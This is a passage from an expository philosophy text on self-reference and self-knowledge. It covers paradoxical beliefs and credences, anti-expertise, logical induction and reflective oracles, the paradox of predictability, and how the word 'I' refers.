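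Caie compares B with the sentence "This sentence is not necessarily true", which also leads to a contradiction. The steps are the same, except that "necessarily" replaces "Iris believes that". So anyone who can block one argument by changing the logic can block the other in the same way.

The logic with the values 0, 0.5 and 1 provides a simple example of how this works. The value of "Iris believes that B is true" is the lowest value that B has in any of the possibilities her beliefs leave open. If B has the same value in all of them, "Iris believes that B is true" has that value too. But B is the negation of that sentence, so B's value must also equal 1 minus the sentence's value, which is possible only if both values are 0.5. "Iris believes that she believes B" also gets 0.5, so her opinion about her belief matches the belief exactly. Caie proves that in models of this kind Iris can understand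 B, know her own mind, avoid contradictory beliefs and believe everything that follows from what she believes.

Iris can't solve the puzzle by rejecting both B and its negation, as Field recommends for borderline claims such as "Ben is tall". According to *A Paradox of Rejection*, some philosophers who give up classical logic may allow her to reject both. But if she rejects B, she definitely doesn't believe it. She can tell that she doesn't, so she can tell that B is true even though she rejects it. Caie concludes that because B is indeterminate, her state of mind about it must be too.

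Caie claims only that someone who already gives up classical logic for the liar should do the same for claims about belief. His reason is that, other things being equal, we should prefer a description of a person's mind that makes her more rational. He doesn't claim that classical logic is wrong, and he thinks we should divide our confidence roughly equally among the main treatments of the liar. Someone who keeps classical logic can't use his solution, and even someone who gives it up for the liar might doubt that minds have to be as rational as we can describe them.

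Caie's proposal also fits some theories of belief better than others. Suppose each belief is a separate brain state, like a sentence in a belief box. Then Iris believes B if and only if her brain is in a certain state. If it is always definite whether her brain is in that state, it is also definite whether she believes B. A defender of this theory could say that it is sometimes vague what state a brain is in, or agree with Moore and Botterill that it is vague how much influence a stored sentence must have to count as a belief. But nothing guarantees that either kind of vagueness would arise whenever someone considered a sentence like B.

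The proposal works better if a person's beliefs are a single state that rules out some possibilities and leaves others open. She believes whatever is true in all the open possibilities, and no separate part of her brain has to correspond to her belief in B. If B is indeterminate in those possibilities, it is indeterminate whether she believes it. Caie shows that such a state can still explain her actions, because the usual calculations of which action has the best expected result work.

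One objection is that the puzzle returns with a new sentence, D: "I do not definitely believe that D is true." If it is indeterminate whether Iris believes D, she doesn't definitely believe it, so D is true, and she seems able to work this out. A defender could reply that it is indeterminate whether her belief in D is indeterminate, but then a further sentence will raise the same problem, and so on without end. Perhaps an endless series of mental states is no worse than the endless series of credences between 0 and 1. But different credences lead a person to accept different bets, and it is hard to say what difference these further states would make.

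### Leaving it unsettled what she may believe

A rival view is that Iris definitely believes B or definitely doesn't, but it is indeterminate whether rationality permits her attitude. The rational requirements she faces conflict, and the conflict can be resolved in more than one way. A supervaluationist can treat each resolution as a way of making "rational" precise. On some resolutions she is permitted to believe B, and on others she isn't. So whatever she does is neither definitely permissible nor definitely impermissible.

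This view doesn't need a strange new state of mind, and it fits the belief-box picture. It also keeps a weaker form of the possibility principle, since Iris never has to do anything definitely irrational. But if she definitely believes B, she can see that her belief is false, and if she definitely doesn't, she can see that she is failing to believe something true. It is hard to accept that such an obvious fault leaves it unsettled whether she is rational. On Caie's view she has neither fault, because she neither definitely has a false belief nor definitely lacks a true one.

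The rival view also gives Iris no advice, because it favours neither attitude. It could still be correct, since there may be no advice to give. But it doesn't support the idea that questions about what one believes can lack answers, because on this view "Do I believe B?" has a determinate answer and only "May I believe B?" lacks one.

### Learning that one is usually wrong

B is an artificial sentence, but people can also get evidence that their ordinary beliefs tend to be false. Egan and Elga (2005), in *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid*, distinguish unreliable people, whose beliefs don't track the truth well, from anti-reliable people, whose beliefs tend to be false. In one of their examples, a geologist called Professor X studies the record of a Professor Z, finds that Z's beliefs about geology are highly inaccurate, and then discovers that she is Professor Z.

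Egan and Elga think that someone who learns she is an anti-expert, a person whose beliefs on a subject are reliably wrong, should change her opinions so that she is no longer one. Suppose she has a credence of 0.9 in each of 20 geological claims. If she knows her credences and they follow the laws of probability, she expects two of the claims to be false. She can't keep those credences if she accepts, based on her record, that she should expect 18 to be false.

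Reversing her opinions might work if the record covers only her past judgements. It wouldn't help the man in another of Egan and Elga's examples, which Bowen recounts in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality* (2021). His considered judgement about whether to turn left or right is always wrong, even after he allows for his poor sense of direction. He can at least stop having an opinion about it. That wouldn't help Iris, because having no opinion about B makes B true.

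The philosopher Roy Sorensen argued that nobody can rationally accept that she is an anti-expert, even about a single claim. Iris would then have to refuse to accept that B is true if and only if she doesn't believe it, even though this follows from B's wording. Caie calls this "ostrich rationality" because it requires her to ignore her evidence.

Egan and Elga's result assumes that a rational person is certain what her credences are. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemic Self-Respect*, rejects this assumption because even a perfectly rational person couldn't be certain that she never makes mistakes about herself. Suppose psychologists tell a man that he, like most people, probably has a credence of about 1 in 10,000 that he is the Messiah. He can reasonably distrust this credence, even if he has it, and think the real probability is less than one in a million.

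But Christensen agrees that there are limits to such distrust. Suppose a woman is 90% sure that her credence in sunshine tomorrow is 0.8, but thinks that, if her credence is 0.8, the chance of sunshine is only 0.6. Then her credence in sunshine should be between 0.54 and 0.64. If her credence really is 0.8, her credences don't fit together. Bommarito (2010), in *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise*, goes further, describing cases in which real people are more rational for regarding themselves as anti-experts. These cases don't refute Egan and Elga's calculation, because real people don't have the perfect self-knowledge it assumes.

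### A sentence about one's own confidence

The puzzle about B also has a numerical version. Let C be the sentence "My credence in C is below 0.5". If Iris's credence in C is 0.3, C is true, and since she knows this, her credence should be 1. If it is 0.7, C is false, and her credence should be 0. A credence of exactly 0.5 does not avoid the problem, because C is then false too.

A credence can affect what it is about without causing this trouble, as in two examples from the philosopher Hilary Greaves that Bowen discusses. In one, a climber must leap across a chasm, and his chance of success equals his confidence that he will succeed. In the other, Alice's insecure boss prefers modest people, so her chance of promotion is 1 minus her credence that she will get it. In the table, a credence is stable if it equals the probability it produces.

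| Credence | Chance that the climber succeeds | Chance that Alice gets promoted | Probability that C is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Every credence is stable for the climber, but only 0.5 is stable for Alice. No credence is stable for Iris, because the probability that C is true jumps from 1 to 0 without taking any value in between.

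As Bowen explains, Caie later concluded that Iris's credences in C and its negation should not add up to 1. By his measure of accuracy, she does best with a credence of 0.5 in C and 1 in its negation. If she bet accordingly, she would pay 50p for a ticket worth £1 if C is true, and £1 for a ticket worth £1 if C is false. One of the tickets must win, so she would spend £1.50 to get back £1. Campbell-Moore (2016), in *Self-referential probability*, suggests that people shouldn't bet according to their credences in this case.

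Another response is to drop the assumption that Iris knows her own credences perfectly. Suppose she can tell her credence only to within 0.05 and considers every value in that range equally likely. If her credence in C is 0.5, she will think it equally likely to be above or below 0.5, so she should give C a credence of 0.5, which she already does. Caie works through a similar case with a threshold of 0.9 and finds a stable credence of about 0.86.

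Caie doesn't think this solves the puzzle, because he sees no good reason why more exact self-knowledge should be impossible or irrational. Christensen's point that nobody should be certain about her own mind is relevant but not enough. Suppose Iris is always 99% confident of the correct answer to whether her credence in C is below 0.5. The probability she should give C then jumps from 0.99 to 0.01 at the threshold, so she still has no stable credence. To have one, her uncertainty needs to change gradually near the threshold. That seems realistic for humans, who can't tell a credence of 0.2 from one of 0.2000000001, but a perfect reasoner might be able to.

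### Ranges of credence and a program that learns

Bowen's solution is for Iris to suspend judgement about C. Bowen represents this with imprecise credences, a set of numbers instead of a single one. Iris's set might include every number from 0 to 1, both below and above 0.5, so she has no single credence that makes C true or false. Her state of mind is determinate, because she definitely suspends judgement.

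A critic could say that if Iris has no single credence in C, then it is false that her credence in C is below 0.5, and she should be confident that C is false. Bowen answers that C is neither true nor false in this situation. But that answer doesn't cover a sentence about the whole set, such as E: "Every credence in my set for E is below 0.5." If her set for E runs from 0 to 1, E is false, so her credence in E should be 0. But if 0 is the only credence in her set, E is true. Bowen responds that in this case it is indeterminate which set Iris has, and that further sentences of this kind require further levels of indeterminacy. So even this account, which treats suspending judgement about C as a determinate state, makes some questions about one's own attitudes indeterminate.

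Campbell-Moore has also developed a formal theory in which some self-referential sentences have only a range of probabilities. Campbell-Moore's *Indeterminate Truth and Credences* uses a form of supervaluation to find indeterminate states that don't undermine themselves. The table suggests how this could work for C. A credence of 0 leads to 1 and a credence of 1 leads to 0, so the two credences taken together lead back to the same pair, even though neither leads to itself.

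A different approach gives every sentence an exact probability but allows that probability to be slightly wrong. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant and colleagues describe a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims, including claims about itself, and revises them every day. The program treats these probabilities as prices, and its design prevents any trader with limited computing power from making unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Each day has its own sentence like C, which is true exactly if the program gives it a probability below 0.5 that day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the program's same-day probabilities for these sentences approach 0.5, or whatever other threshold between 0 and 1 the sentences use.

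Suppose the program kept setting the price at 49p or less for a ticket that pays £1 if the day's sentence is true. The sentence would be true on each of those days, so a trader could keep buying tickets that were certain to win. If it kept setting the price at 51p or more, the trader could profit by selling tickets that were certain to lose. These strategies stop working close to 50p, because the method considers only traders whose purchases change smoothly with the price, and such traders can't switch from buying to selling exactly at the threshold.

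*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) gives a human example. Someone asks you how likely it is that at 10 a.m. tomorrow you will give this very claim a probability below 80%. If you are sure you will, you should give it a high probability, which would make it false. If you are sure you won't, you should give it a low probability, which would make it true. By analogy with the program, your probability should end up so close to 80% that you can't tell which side it will be on. The question will still have a determinate answer at 10 a.m., but the answer will depend on a difference in your confidence too small to predict.

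## Asking a predictor what one will do

Someone who can't tell how confident she will be tomorrow could ask an answerer who knows more than she does. But even an answerer who knows everything can't answer some questions truthfully. For example, a truthful god can't reply yes or no to "Will you answer no to this question?", because either reply would be false. In Rabern and Rabern's puzzle, the god must answer but cannot say anything false, so its head explodes.

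Only the god who has to answer has difficulty. In *The Open Universe*, Ismael describes a computer that is supposed to answer every question of physical fact, and someone asks it whether the answer about to appear on its screen is "no". The question is about an ordinary event, which will either happen or not. Any other computer could answer truthfully, and so could the same computer at any other time. This computer can't answer truthfully now because its answer produces or prevents the event.

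A god's failure to answer can be informative. Suppose A is a truthful god, and the god next to it, B, is called Zephyr, Eurus or Aeolus. Rabern and Rabern ask A, in effect, "Is B Eurus, or is B Zephyr and you will answer no to this question?" A can truthfully say yes if B is Eurus and no if B is Aeolus. If B is Zephyr, neither answer would be truthful, and A's head explodes. An onlooker can therefore tell which of the three names B has, whereas a yes-or-no question normally separates only two possibilities.

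### A voter who defies every forecast

People can put a predictor in a similar position, except that some time passes between the answer and the event that makes it false. *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009) gives a simple version, which assumes a deterministic universe, where the laws of nature and the state of the world at one time fix everything that happens later. In this version, Leila will vote in a referendum at noon. At eleven, a predictor with complete information and unlimited computing power must write 1 on a slip of paper if she will vote yes, or 0 if she will vote no. Leila, a contrary agent, then reads the slip and does the opposite of what it predicts.

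Let P be the number on the slip and A be Leila's vote. Leila votes the opposite of the prediction, so A = not-P. The prediction is correct only if P = A, which would require P = not-P. Neither 0 nor 1 satisfies this. Philosophers call this the paradox of predictability.

Learning more about Leila's brain wouldn't help the predictor, since the equation would stay the same. The paradox doesn't depend on free will either, because anyone could build a box that lights a red bulb when someone enters the prediction "green" and a green bulb when they enter "red".

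The question of how Leila will vote still has a determinate answer. Suppose the predictor's program makes it write 0 whenever it can't find a correct prediction. It will then write 0, and she will vote yes. An observer outside the universe, who could calculate everything without affecting anything, could predict both events. The predictor can work out both too, so it can know that she will vote yes, but it can't write this on the slip without making it false.

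Rummens and Cuypers explain the difference by counting equations. The laws and the initial state of the universe fix both the prediction, P, and the action, A, which gives two equations for two unknowns. Requiring the prediction to be correct adds a third equation, P = A, which may conflict with the other two. The outside observer's prediction, P*, isn't an event in the universe, so it is a new unknown. There are now three equations for three unknowns, and the observer can always satisfy the last one by setting P* equal to A.

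Leila can't defy this observer by working out P* for herself. P* is by definition whatever she ends up doing, so defying it would mean doing the opposite of what she does.

In *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability*, Rummens (2022) suggests dropping the idea of an observer outside the universe because nobody knows what powers such an observer would have. The conclusion doesn't depend on such an observer, because the predictor could seal a note with the word "yes" in an envelope and hand Leila a slip with a 0 on it. When she opened the envelope after voting, she would find a correct prediction.

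Few people are as contrary as Leila. A fatalistic voter who always did what the slip predicted would make A equal to P, so either number would be correct. Most people are between these extremes. A man who hears that he will help his neighbour mend a shed may see no reason not to, but he may refuse if he learns that the predictor is trying to manipulate him. Rummens and Cuypers call this ability to follow or defy a prediction "take-it-or-leave-it control", and argue that people could have it in a deterministic universe.

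### Whether she has to believe the forecast

Feucht (1999) explains that the physicist and brain researcher Donald MacKay held that a free choice is logically indeterminate even if it is physically predictable.

Suppose a scientist scans Leila's brain and calculates that she will choose tea at four o'clock. MacKay assumed that a person's brain changes whenever her beliefs do. The scientist's calculation describes a brain without the belief "I will choose tea", so if Leila comes to believe the prediction, the calculation no longer describes her. The scientist could redo it for a brain with this belief, but the new calculation would describe her only if she accepted it. MacKay concluded that there is no prediction of her choice that she would be right to believe and wrong to disbelieve. In his terms, no such prediction has an unconditional claim on her assent. People watching through a window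 could still be right to believe the original prediction.

This claim is too strong, because a change in Leila's brain need not change her choice. If she detests coffee and the only other drink is tea, she will choose tea whether or not she believes the prediction, so she would be wrong to disbelieve it.

MacKay's claim is more plausible when her choice depends on what she believes about it, but even then it doesn't show that there is no fact about what she will choose. Rummens and Cuypers object that MacKay counts a prediction as true only if it would be true whether or not she heard and believed it. Other truths don't have to meet this standard. "There is a surprise party tonight, and Leila has no idea" can be true even though it would be false if Leila believed it. In the same way, there may be a true prediction of her choice that she can't correctly believe.

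In 1965 the philosopher Michael Scriven used a version of the paradox in which nobody announces the prediction. Leila has the same information and computing power as the predictor, so she works out its prediction and does the opposite. Scriven inferred that the information must imply either a false prediction or no prediction.

Rummens and Cuypers point out that it is a mistake in this argument to equate what a body of information implies with what someone in the universe derives from it. The two can differ because deriving something is a physical event with effects of its own. In Leila's case, the information implies that the predictor will arrive at 0, that she will work this out, and that she will vote yes. So it implies the correct answer, even though the predictor never announces it.

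Several of Scriven's critics thought the outcome depended on who could calculate faster. The predictor might anticipate Leila's reaction, she might anticipate that, and so on until noon. A fast enough predictor could succeed, but only by waiting until Leila had no time left to react, which would hardly be a prediction. Rummens and Cuypers avoid this problem by requiring the predictor to commit to a prediction at eleven.

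### What the paradox shows about determinism

A predictor that always announces correctly what an agent will do and an agent that always does otherwise can't both succeed. Ismael (2019) concludes in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* that nothing inside the universe could be a perfect predictor, even if determinism is true. In Newton's physics, someone could know about any number of past events and still be unable to deduce what comes next unless she also knew that her list of events was complete, because something missing from it might interfere. In Einstein's physics, no signal travels faster than light, so if a flash from a distant star reaches Leila at half past eleven, nobody near her could have known about it at eleven.

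This is a good reason to doubt that anyone could predict everything, but it doesn't explain the paradox, because predicting what a box with two light bulbs will do seldom requires information about distant stars.

Syrakos (2024), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, makes a similar objection with a miniature universe that contains a row of five dominoes, a heavy block and two slots for the block. The first domino is about to fall and knock over the rest. The block will prop up the last domino if it is in one slot, but not if it is in the other. To indicate that the last domino will fall, a predictor must put the block in the slot where it props the domino up, and to indicate that it will stand, he must use the other slot. He therefore can't give a correct prediction, even though he knows everything about this universe.

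Syrakos concludes that the predictor has received an impossible instruction. Without the word "predict", the instruction is either to put the block where it props up the domino and still have the domino fall, or to put the block elsewhere and still have the domino stand. Nobody would expect determinism to make this possible. In another of his examples, a person must fill in a square with a pencil to indicate that the square will be empty.

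Garrett and Joaquin (2021), in *Ismael on the Paradox of Predictability*, also think we can resolve the paradox without denying that perfect predictors are possible. They consider someone who claims to predict correctly that a friend will eat eggs tomorrow morning, but adds that the friend will refuse them because of this prediction. This person is describing something impossible, and it would be impossible no matter who said it or whether the universe is deterministic.

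In *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, Dorst agrees that the situation is logically impossible but wants to know why. He finds it mysterious that a contrary device that someone will switch on tomorrow could stop a predictor from knowing something today. He defends an explanation that Ismael gave in 2016 and later abandoned. On this view, the laws of nature are patterns in everything that ever happens, including in the future, and they don't make things happen. A predictor with a contrary device in its future therefore can't already know all the laws.

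This explanation requires a controversial theory of laws, and there is probably nothing for it to explain. The predictor with the sealed envelope knew how Leila would vote. A future contrary device needn't stop a predictor from knowing what it will do, as long as the predictor gives the device a different answer.

Syrakos accepts limits on how well a machine can predict itself. Suppose a computer could simulate its own future at twice the speed of real time. After 30 seconds, its memory would describe its state at 60 seconds. But that state would include a description of its state at 120 seconds, which would include a description of its state at 240 seconds, and so on. A finite memory would contain the computer's entire future, which is impossible unless nothing in it ever changes. This rules out complete self-prediction, but it doesn't rule out knowing particular things about one's future.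 A woman who has packed her bags and bought a ticket can predict that she will catch a train without simulating her brain.

In *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, Takács draws a much bigger conclusion from the paradox, that scientific determinism contradicts itself. In her main example, a superintelligent computer must predict whether a blue or a red bulb will light up at noon by pressing the button of that color at 11:59. A simple circuit called the Negator then lights the other bulb. Takács assumes that the computer predicts every event correctly, but the Negator makes this prediction wrong, which contradicts the assumption.

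The argument refutes the assumption that something in the universe could correctly announce every event in advance. But Takács applies it to determinism by defining "scientific determinism" as equivalent to predictability. Determinism in the usual sense is only the claim that earlier states and the laws of nature fix later states. The Negator is deterministic in this sense, since the red bulb lights up whenever the computer presses the blue button.

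Takács also argues that people can't predict their own decisions even when they aren't trying to be contrary. In the example, a man called Peter reads an accurate prediction of his decision on a monitor. Reading it changes his brain, so the prediction may no longer be accurate. The argument has the same gap as MacKay's. Peter's brain could change without changing his decision, so the argument doesn't show that the prediction will always become false.

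Takács also cites the philosopher Victor Gijsbers for support, who traces the paradox to a theorem by Alan Turing. Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Rummens replies that everything can be worked out in some clear examples of the paradox. Leila's vote is one, given the predictor's rule for what to write when it is stuck. Turing's theorem also doesn't imply that anything is indeterminate. Each program either eventually stops or never does, even though no single method can determine which in every case.

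### Predictions that remain correct after people hear them

In 1968 the philosopher Alvin Goldman argued that, in some deterministic universes, someone could read a complete and accurate book about her own life, including her future, without making it inaccurate. The writer would have to allow for the effect of every sentence on the reader. For example, a reader named Leila might read that she will stay in the library until five, and then stay because she is enjoying the book. But if she were determined to defy whatever she read, any sentence she read about when she would leave would be false. Rummens and Cuypers accept that such a book is possible, but they think its existence would be a fluke, because at every point where reading it affected what Leila did, there would have to be a sentence that remained true after she read it.

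A prediction is called a fixed point if it is still correct after being announced. The idea also applies to predictions that give probabilities. Suppose a predictor tells Omar that the probability that he will go to a party is *x*. Let *f*(*x*) be the probability that he will go, given that he has heard this. The prediction is still correct if *f*(*x*) = *x*.

Suppose first that Omar is mildly contrary, so he wants to go less the more confidently people expect him. Let *f*(*x*) = 0.8 − 0.5*x* be the probability that he goes if he is told *x*, and let the probability be 0.7 if he is told nothing. The predictor can correctly write 0.7 in a private notebook. But if it tells him 0.7, the probability falls to 0.8 − 0.35 = 0.45, and the announcement is wrong. To find a correct announcement, the predictor must solve *x* = 0.8 − 0.5*x*, which gives *x* of about 0.53.

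The predictor could also find this number by trial and error, without telling Omar about the attempts. If it starts with 0.8, the formula gives 0.4. Putting 0.4 into the formula gives 0.6, and repeating this gives 0.5 and then 0.55. Each result is half as far from the solution as the one before.

Now suppose Omar is completely contrary. He is certain to go if the announced probability is below 0.5 and certain to stay home if it is 0.5 or higher. No announcement is correct, for the same reason that Iris had no stable credence in the sentence about her own confidence.

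Finally, suppose Omar tends to do what people expect, and *f*(*x*) = *x*²(3 − 2*x*). One solution of *x*²(3 − 2*x*) = *x* is 0. For any other solution, we can divide both sides by *x* and rearrange to get 2*x*² − 3*x* + 1 = 0, or (2*x* − 1)(*x* − 1) = 0, so the other solutions are 0.5 and 1. Here is the probability that Omar will go, given various announcements.

| Announced probability | Mildly contrary | Completely contrary | Does what people expect |
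|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.65 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0 | 1 |

When Omar does what people expect, three different announcements would be correct, so how likely he is to go depends on what the predictor tells him as well as on facts about Omar. If the number the predictor will announce is already settled, the question has a determinate answer. If the predictor is free to choose, it can get him to go to the party or stay home without saying anything false. Ismael (2019) makes a similar point about a machine asked, "Is the answer to this question yes?" Either answer would be true, so the machine can choose the one whose effects it prefers.

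The solution at 0.5 is also unstable. If the predictor announces 0.6, the probability becomes about 0.65. If it then announces 0.65, the probability rises again, and further corrections move it towards 1. If the predictor starts at 0.4 instead, the corrections move the probability towards 0.

At least one announcement is correct if *f* is continuous, meaning that its graph has no jumps. The graph starts on or above the diagonal line on which *f*(*x*) = *x*, because *f*(0) is at least 0, and ends on or below it, because *f*(1) is at most 1, so it must meet the line somewhere. No announcement is correct for the completely contrary Omar because his graph jumps over the line at 0.5. If the probability instead fell steadily from 1 to 0 as the announcement rose from 0.49 to 0.51, an announcement of 0.5 would be correct.

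In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, used this kind of reasoning to show that a published prediction about elections or prices can be correct even though people react to it. This answered a worry about social science, that publishing a prediction must always make it wrong. Suppose a pollster privately finds that 60% of voters support a candidate. Some voters sympathise with the underdog, so the candidate loses 0.2 points for each percentage point above 50 in the published figure. If the pollster publishes 60%, the candidate will get 58%, but if she publishes 58.3%, the prediction will be correct.

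These proofs used a theorem by L. E. J. Brouwer, which also covers predictions of several quantities at once. They show that a correct prediction exists, but not that the pollster can find it, since she would need to know how people will react to each figure she might publish. It is reasonable to assume continuity for a large electorate, because a slight change in the published figure will affect few voters, but not when Leila is the only voter.

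### Restoring consistency by answering at random

In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano described a reflective oracle, a mathematical device that handles contrary agents by sometimes answering at random. It answers questions about computer programs that can flip coins and ask the oracle about other programs or themselves. Each question is whether the probability that a given program will output 1 is greater than a given number. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater and no if it is less. If the two are equal, it may answer at random.

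Suppose a contrary program asks an oracle whether the probability that the program will output 1 is greater than 0.5. It outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. An oracle that always answered yes would be wrong, because the program would never output 1. An oracle that always answered no would also be wrong, because the program would always output 1. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time. The probability is then exactly 0.5, so the rules allow the oracle to answer at random.

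Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proved that a reflective oracle can satisfy these rules for all such programs at once. The result is useful for studying games in which players try to predict each other. Suppose two players each put down a coin, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they don't. If either player could predict the other's choice, the other would have a reason to change it. With a reflective oracle, their predictions are consistent if each player chooses heads half the time.

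The predictor that has to announce Leila's vote can't succeed by flipping a coin to decide whether to write 1 or 0, because she will still do the opposite of whatever it writes. The reflective oracle succeeds because it is asked about probabilities, and because its rules permit either answer when a probability exactly equals the number in the question. So nobody can tell from its answer what the contrary program will do on a particular occasion, unless they know that the program will do the opposite.

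### Decisions as predictions

Leila can also ask herself how she will vote. Ismael (2019) thinks a decision is a kind of self-fulfilling prediction. If someone asks a computer, "What answer is about to appear on your screen?", whatever it displays will be correct. Similarly, Leila can't be wrong in concluding that she has decided to vote yes, because reaching that conclusion is how she decides. Every possible answer is a fixed point.

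This explains a difference that the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe pointed out between two kinds of statement about the future. "I'm going to be sick" is normally a prediction based on evidence, whereas "I'm going to go for a walk" normally expresses an intention. In Ismael's view, expressing an intention helps bring about what it predicts. But deciding to do something doesn't guarantee that one will do it. Someone who decides to exercise every day this month can be certain of her decision and still doubt that she will keep to it.

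Ismael adds that even in a deterministic universe, nothing in Leila's past fixes her decision before she makes it, because influences from elsewhere can still reach her. This doesn't show that the question of how she will vote lacks a determinate answer, since the laws and the state of the whole universe still fix her vote, even if nobody can gather that information beforehand. Her vote would still be fixed if a predictor ran an exact copy of her to find out, although the copy might then wonder which of the two it was.

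### Cancelling a movement that a computer has predicted

In 2016, Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues tested whether people can stop a movement after a computer has predicted it. They trained the computer to detect the readiness potential in real time, using electrodes on the participants' scalps. The readiness potential is a gradual build-up of electrical activity in the brain that often occurs in the last second before a spontaneous movement.

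The participants played a game against the computer. They earned points by pressing a button with one foot whenever they liked while a light was green, but lost points for pressing it after the light turned red. At first the light turned red at random times, while the researchers collected data to train the computer. Then the computer turned the light red whenever it detected that a person was about to move. In the last part, the researchers told the participants about this and asked them to try to be unpredictable.

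Participants could often cancel a movement after the readiness potential had begun if the light turned red more than about 200 milliseconds before the movement was due. If it turned red later, they could not avoid starting to move, though they could sometimes stop before pressing the button all the way down.

The red light worked like an announcement that the person was about to move. When it came early enough, people could make the prediction false. When it came in the last 200 milliseconds before the movement, the computer was in the same position as a predictor that waits until Leila can no longer react. The experiment suggests that the readiness potential doesn't make a movement inevitable. It doesn't rule out a deterministic brain, since the red light changes the brain's state and could cause it to cancel the movement.

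It is also hard to know how many correct predictions people defied. When someone saw the red light and stayed completely still, she may have cancelled a movement, or the computer may have raised a false alarm. Nobody could observe what she would have done if the light had stayed green.

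## What the word "I" refers to

When Leila says "I'm going to vote yes", she may be wrong about how she will vote, but it seems she can't be wrong about whom she means. Kaplan (1977), in *Demonstratives*, traces this to the rule of English that "I" refers to whoever says or writes it.

### A rule that seems to guarantee an answer

Unlike "I", some words can fail to refer to anything. If Leila points at two intertwined vines and says "that vine", she may not have referred to either, because "that" depends on a gesture and hers didn't single out one vine. "I" doesn't need a gesture. On Kaplan's account, a man who says "I" while pointing at his neighbour still refers to himself, and so does a man who says it while believing he is Napoleon.

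The word "I" refers to whoever says it, so it refers to different people when different speakers use it. If Leila and Omar both say "I am hungry", she says something about Leila and he says something about Omar. The reference is still determinate, because the rule and the facts about who is speaking settle whom each sentence is about. The rule even helps make some sentences true whenever someone says them. Anyone who says "I am here now" is right, although she could have been somewhere else.

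### The shopper with the torn sack

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, Perry recalls following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack. The trail got thicker with every lap. Finally he realised that he was the shopper, and he stopped to rearrange the sack in his own cart.

John Perry had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, so that belief can't explain why he stopped looking for the shopper. The belief that John Perry was making a mess wouldn't explain it either, unless he also believed "I am John Perry". If he had thought he was Charles de Gaulle, the belief that de Gaulle was making a mess would have explained it just as well. Perry argues that the same problem arises for every substitute for "I". For example, he could believe that the only bearded philosopher in the shop was making a mess and keep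 looking for that philosopher, because he didn't realize it was him.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) describes a more extreme case from the philosopher David Lewis. Two gods know everything about their world that anyone could state without words like "I" and "here". They know that one god lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and that the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Yet neither knows which god he is. The question "Which one am I?" has a determinate answer for each god, but he can't work it out even from a complete impersonal description of the world.

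Some philosophers doubt that "I" is special in this way, partly because similar puzzles arise without it. Someone can believe that Clark Kent is in the room without believing that Superman is, and act accordingly. *Some comments on Revisiting the Essential Indexical* quotes Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever's claim that "the entire topic is an illusion", but sides with Perry. In *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (2022), Perry still maintains that some words are essential in the sense he intended. The dispute is about how to explain what people do, and both sides can agree that Perry was the messy shopper before he realised it.

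### Anscombe's argument that "I" does not refer

In 1975 the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe argued that "I" doesn't refer to anything, even when the sentence containing it is true. Noonan's *The First Person and "The First Person"* examines in detail one of her arguments, which is that we can't explain "I" as the word each person uses to speak of himself. Suppose John Smith reads out a will that mentions John Horatio Auberon Smith, and doesn't realise that this is his own full name. He has spoken of himself without using "I" or knowing whom he was speaking of. We might add that someone who says "I" must *know* that he is speaking of himself. But then the explanation relies on the word it is supposed to explain, because Smith would express the knowledge he lacks by saying "I am John Horatio Auberon Smith".

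Noonan replies that the rule for "I" does not need the word "himself". Whenever a person *x* uses "I", *x* refers to *x*. No name, description or other pronoun works like this, so the rule does distinguish "I" from other words. A similar rule holds for "here", which refers to the place where someone says it.

In her best-known argument, Anscombe imagines floating in a tank of tepid water, blindfolded, numb and unable to speak. She thinks, "I won't let this happen again!" She still knows what she means by "I", although she can't perceive her body. If "I" worked like "this", it would have to refer to something present to her, and the only thing present is her thinking. "I" would then refer to what she called a stretch of a Cartesian ego, an immaterial thinker that might last no longer than the thought. She found this intolerable and decided that "I" doesn't refer at all.

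As Noonan points out, the argument works only against the idea that "I" is like a name, a description or "this". A woman in the tank could think "It's quiet here" and refer to the place she was in, without perceiving it or having any idea where it was. If "I" is like "here", she doesn't need to perceive herself either. *Referring to Oneself* (1985) adds that Anscombe's own account of when "I" statements are true suggests that the word refers. On that account, what someone asserts with "I" is true if it is true of that person, which is hard to distinguish from saying that "I" refers to the speaker.

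Even if Anscombe were right, first-person questions could still have determinate answers. The question "What does 'I' refer to?" would falsely presuppose that "I" refers to something, but Leila's "I am sitting down" would still be true if Leila was sitting down.

### Four candidates in one chair

We can apply Kaplan's rule only if we can tell who or what is using the word. Suppose Leila is sitting in a chair and thinking. At least four things seem to be there, and each has some claim to be the one thinking "I".

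When a woman says "I", the word could refer to a human organism, which was once an embryo and could survive in a permanent vegetative state. It could also refer to her brain, or the parts of it that produce thought. According to *Who Doesn't Have a Problem of Too Many Thinkers?*, Jeff McMahan and Derek Parfit think that people are roughly the size of a brain. The third candidate, which comes from John Locke, is a person who lasts as long as her memories, beliefs and character continue in the right way. Many of Locke's followers say that this person and the organism are made of the same matter but are different things, because one could outlast the other.

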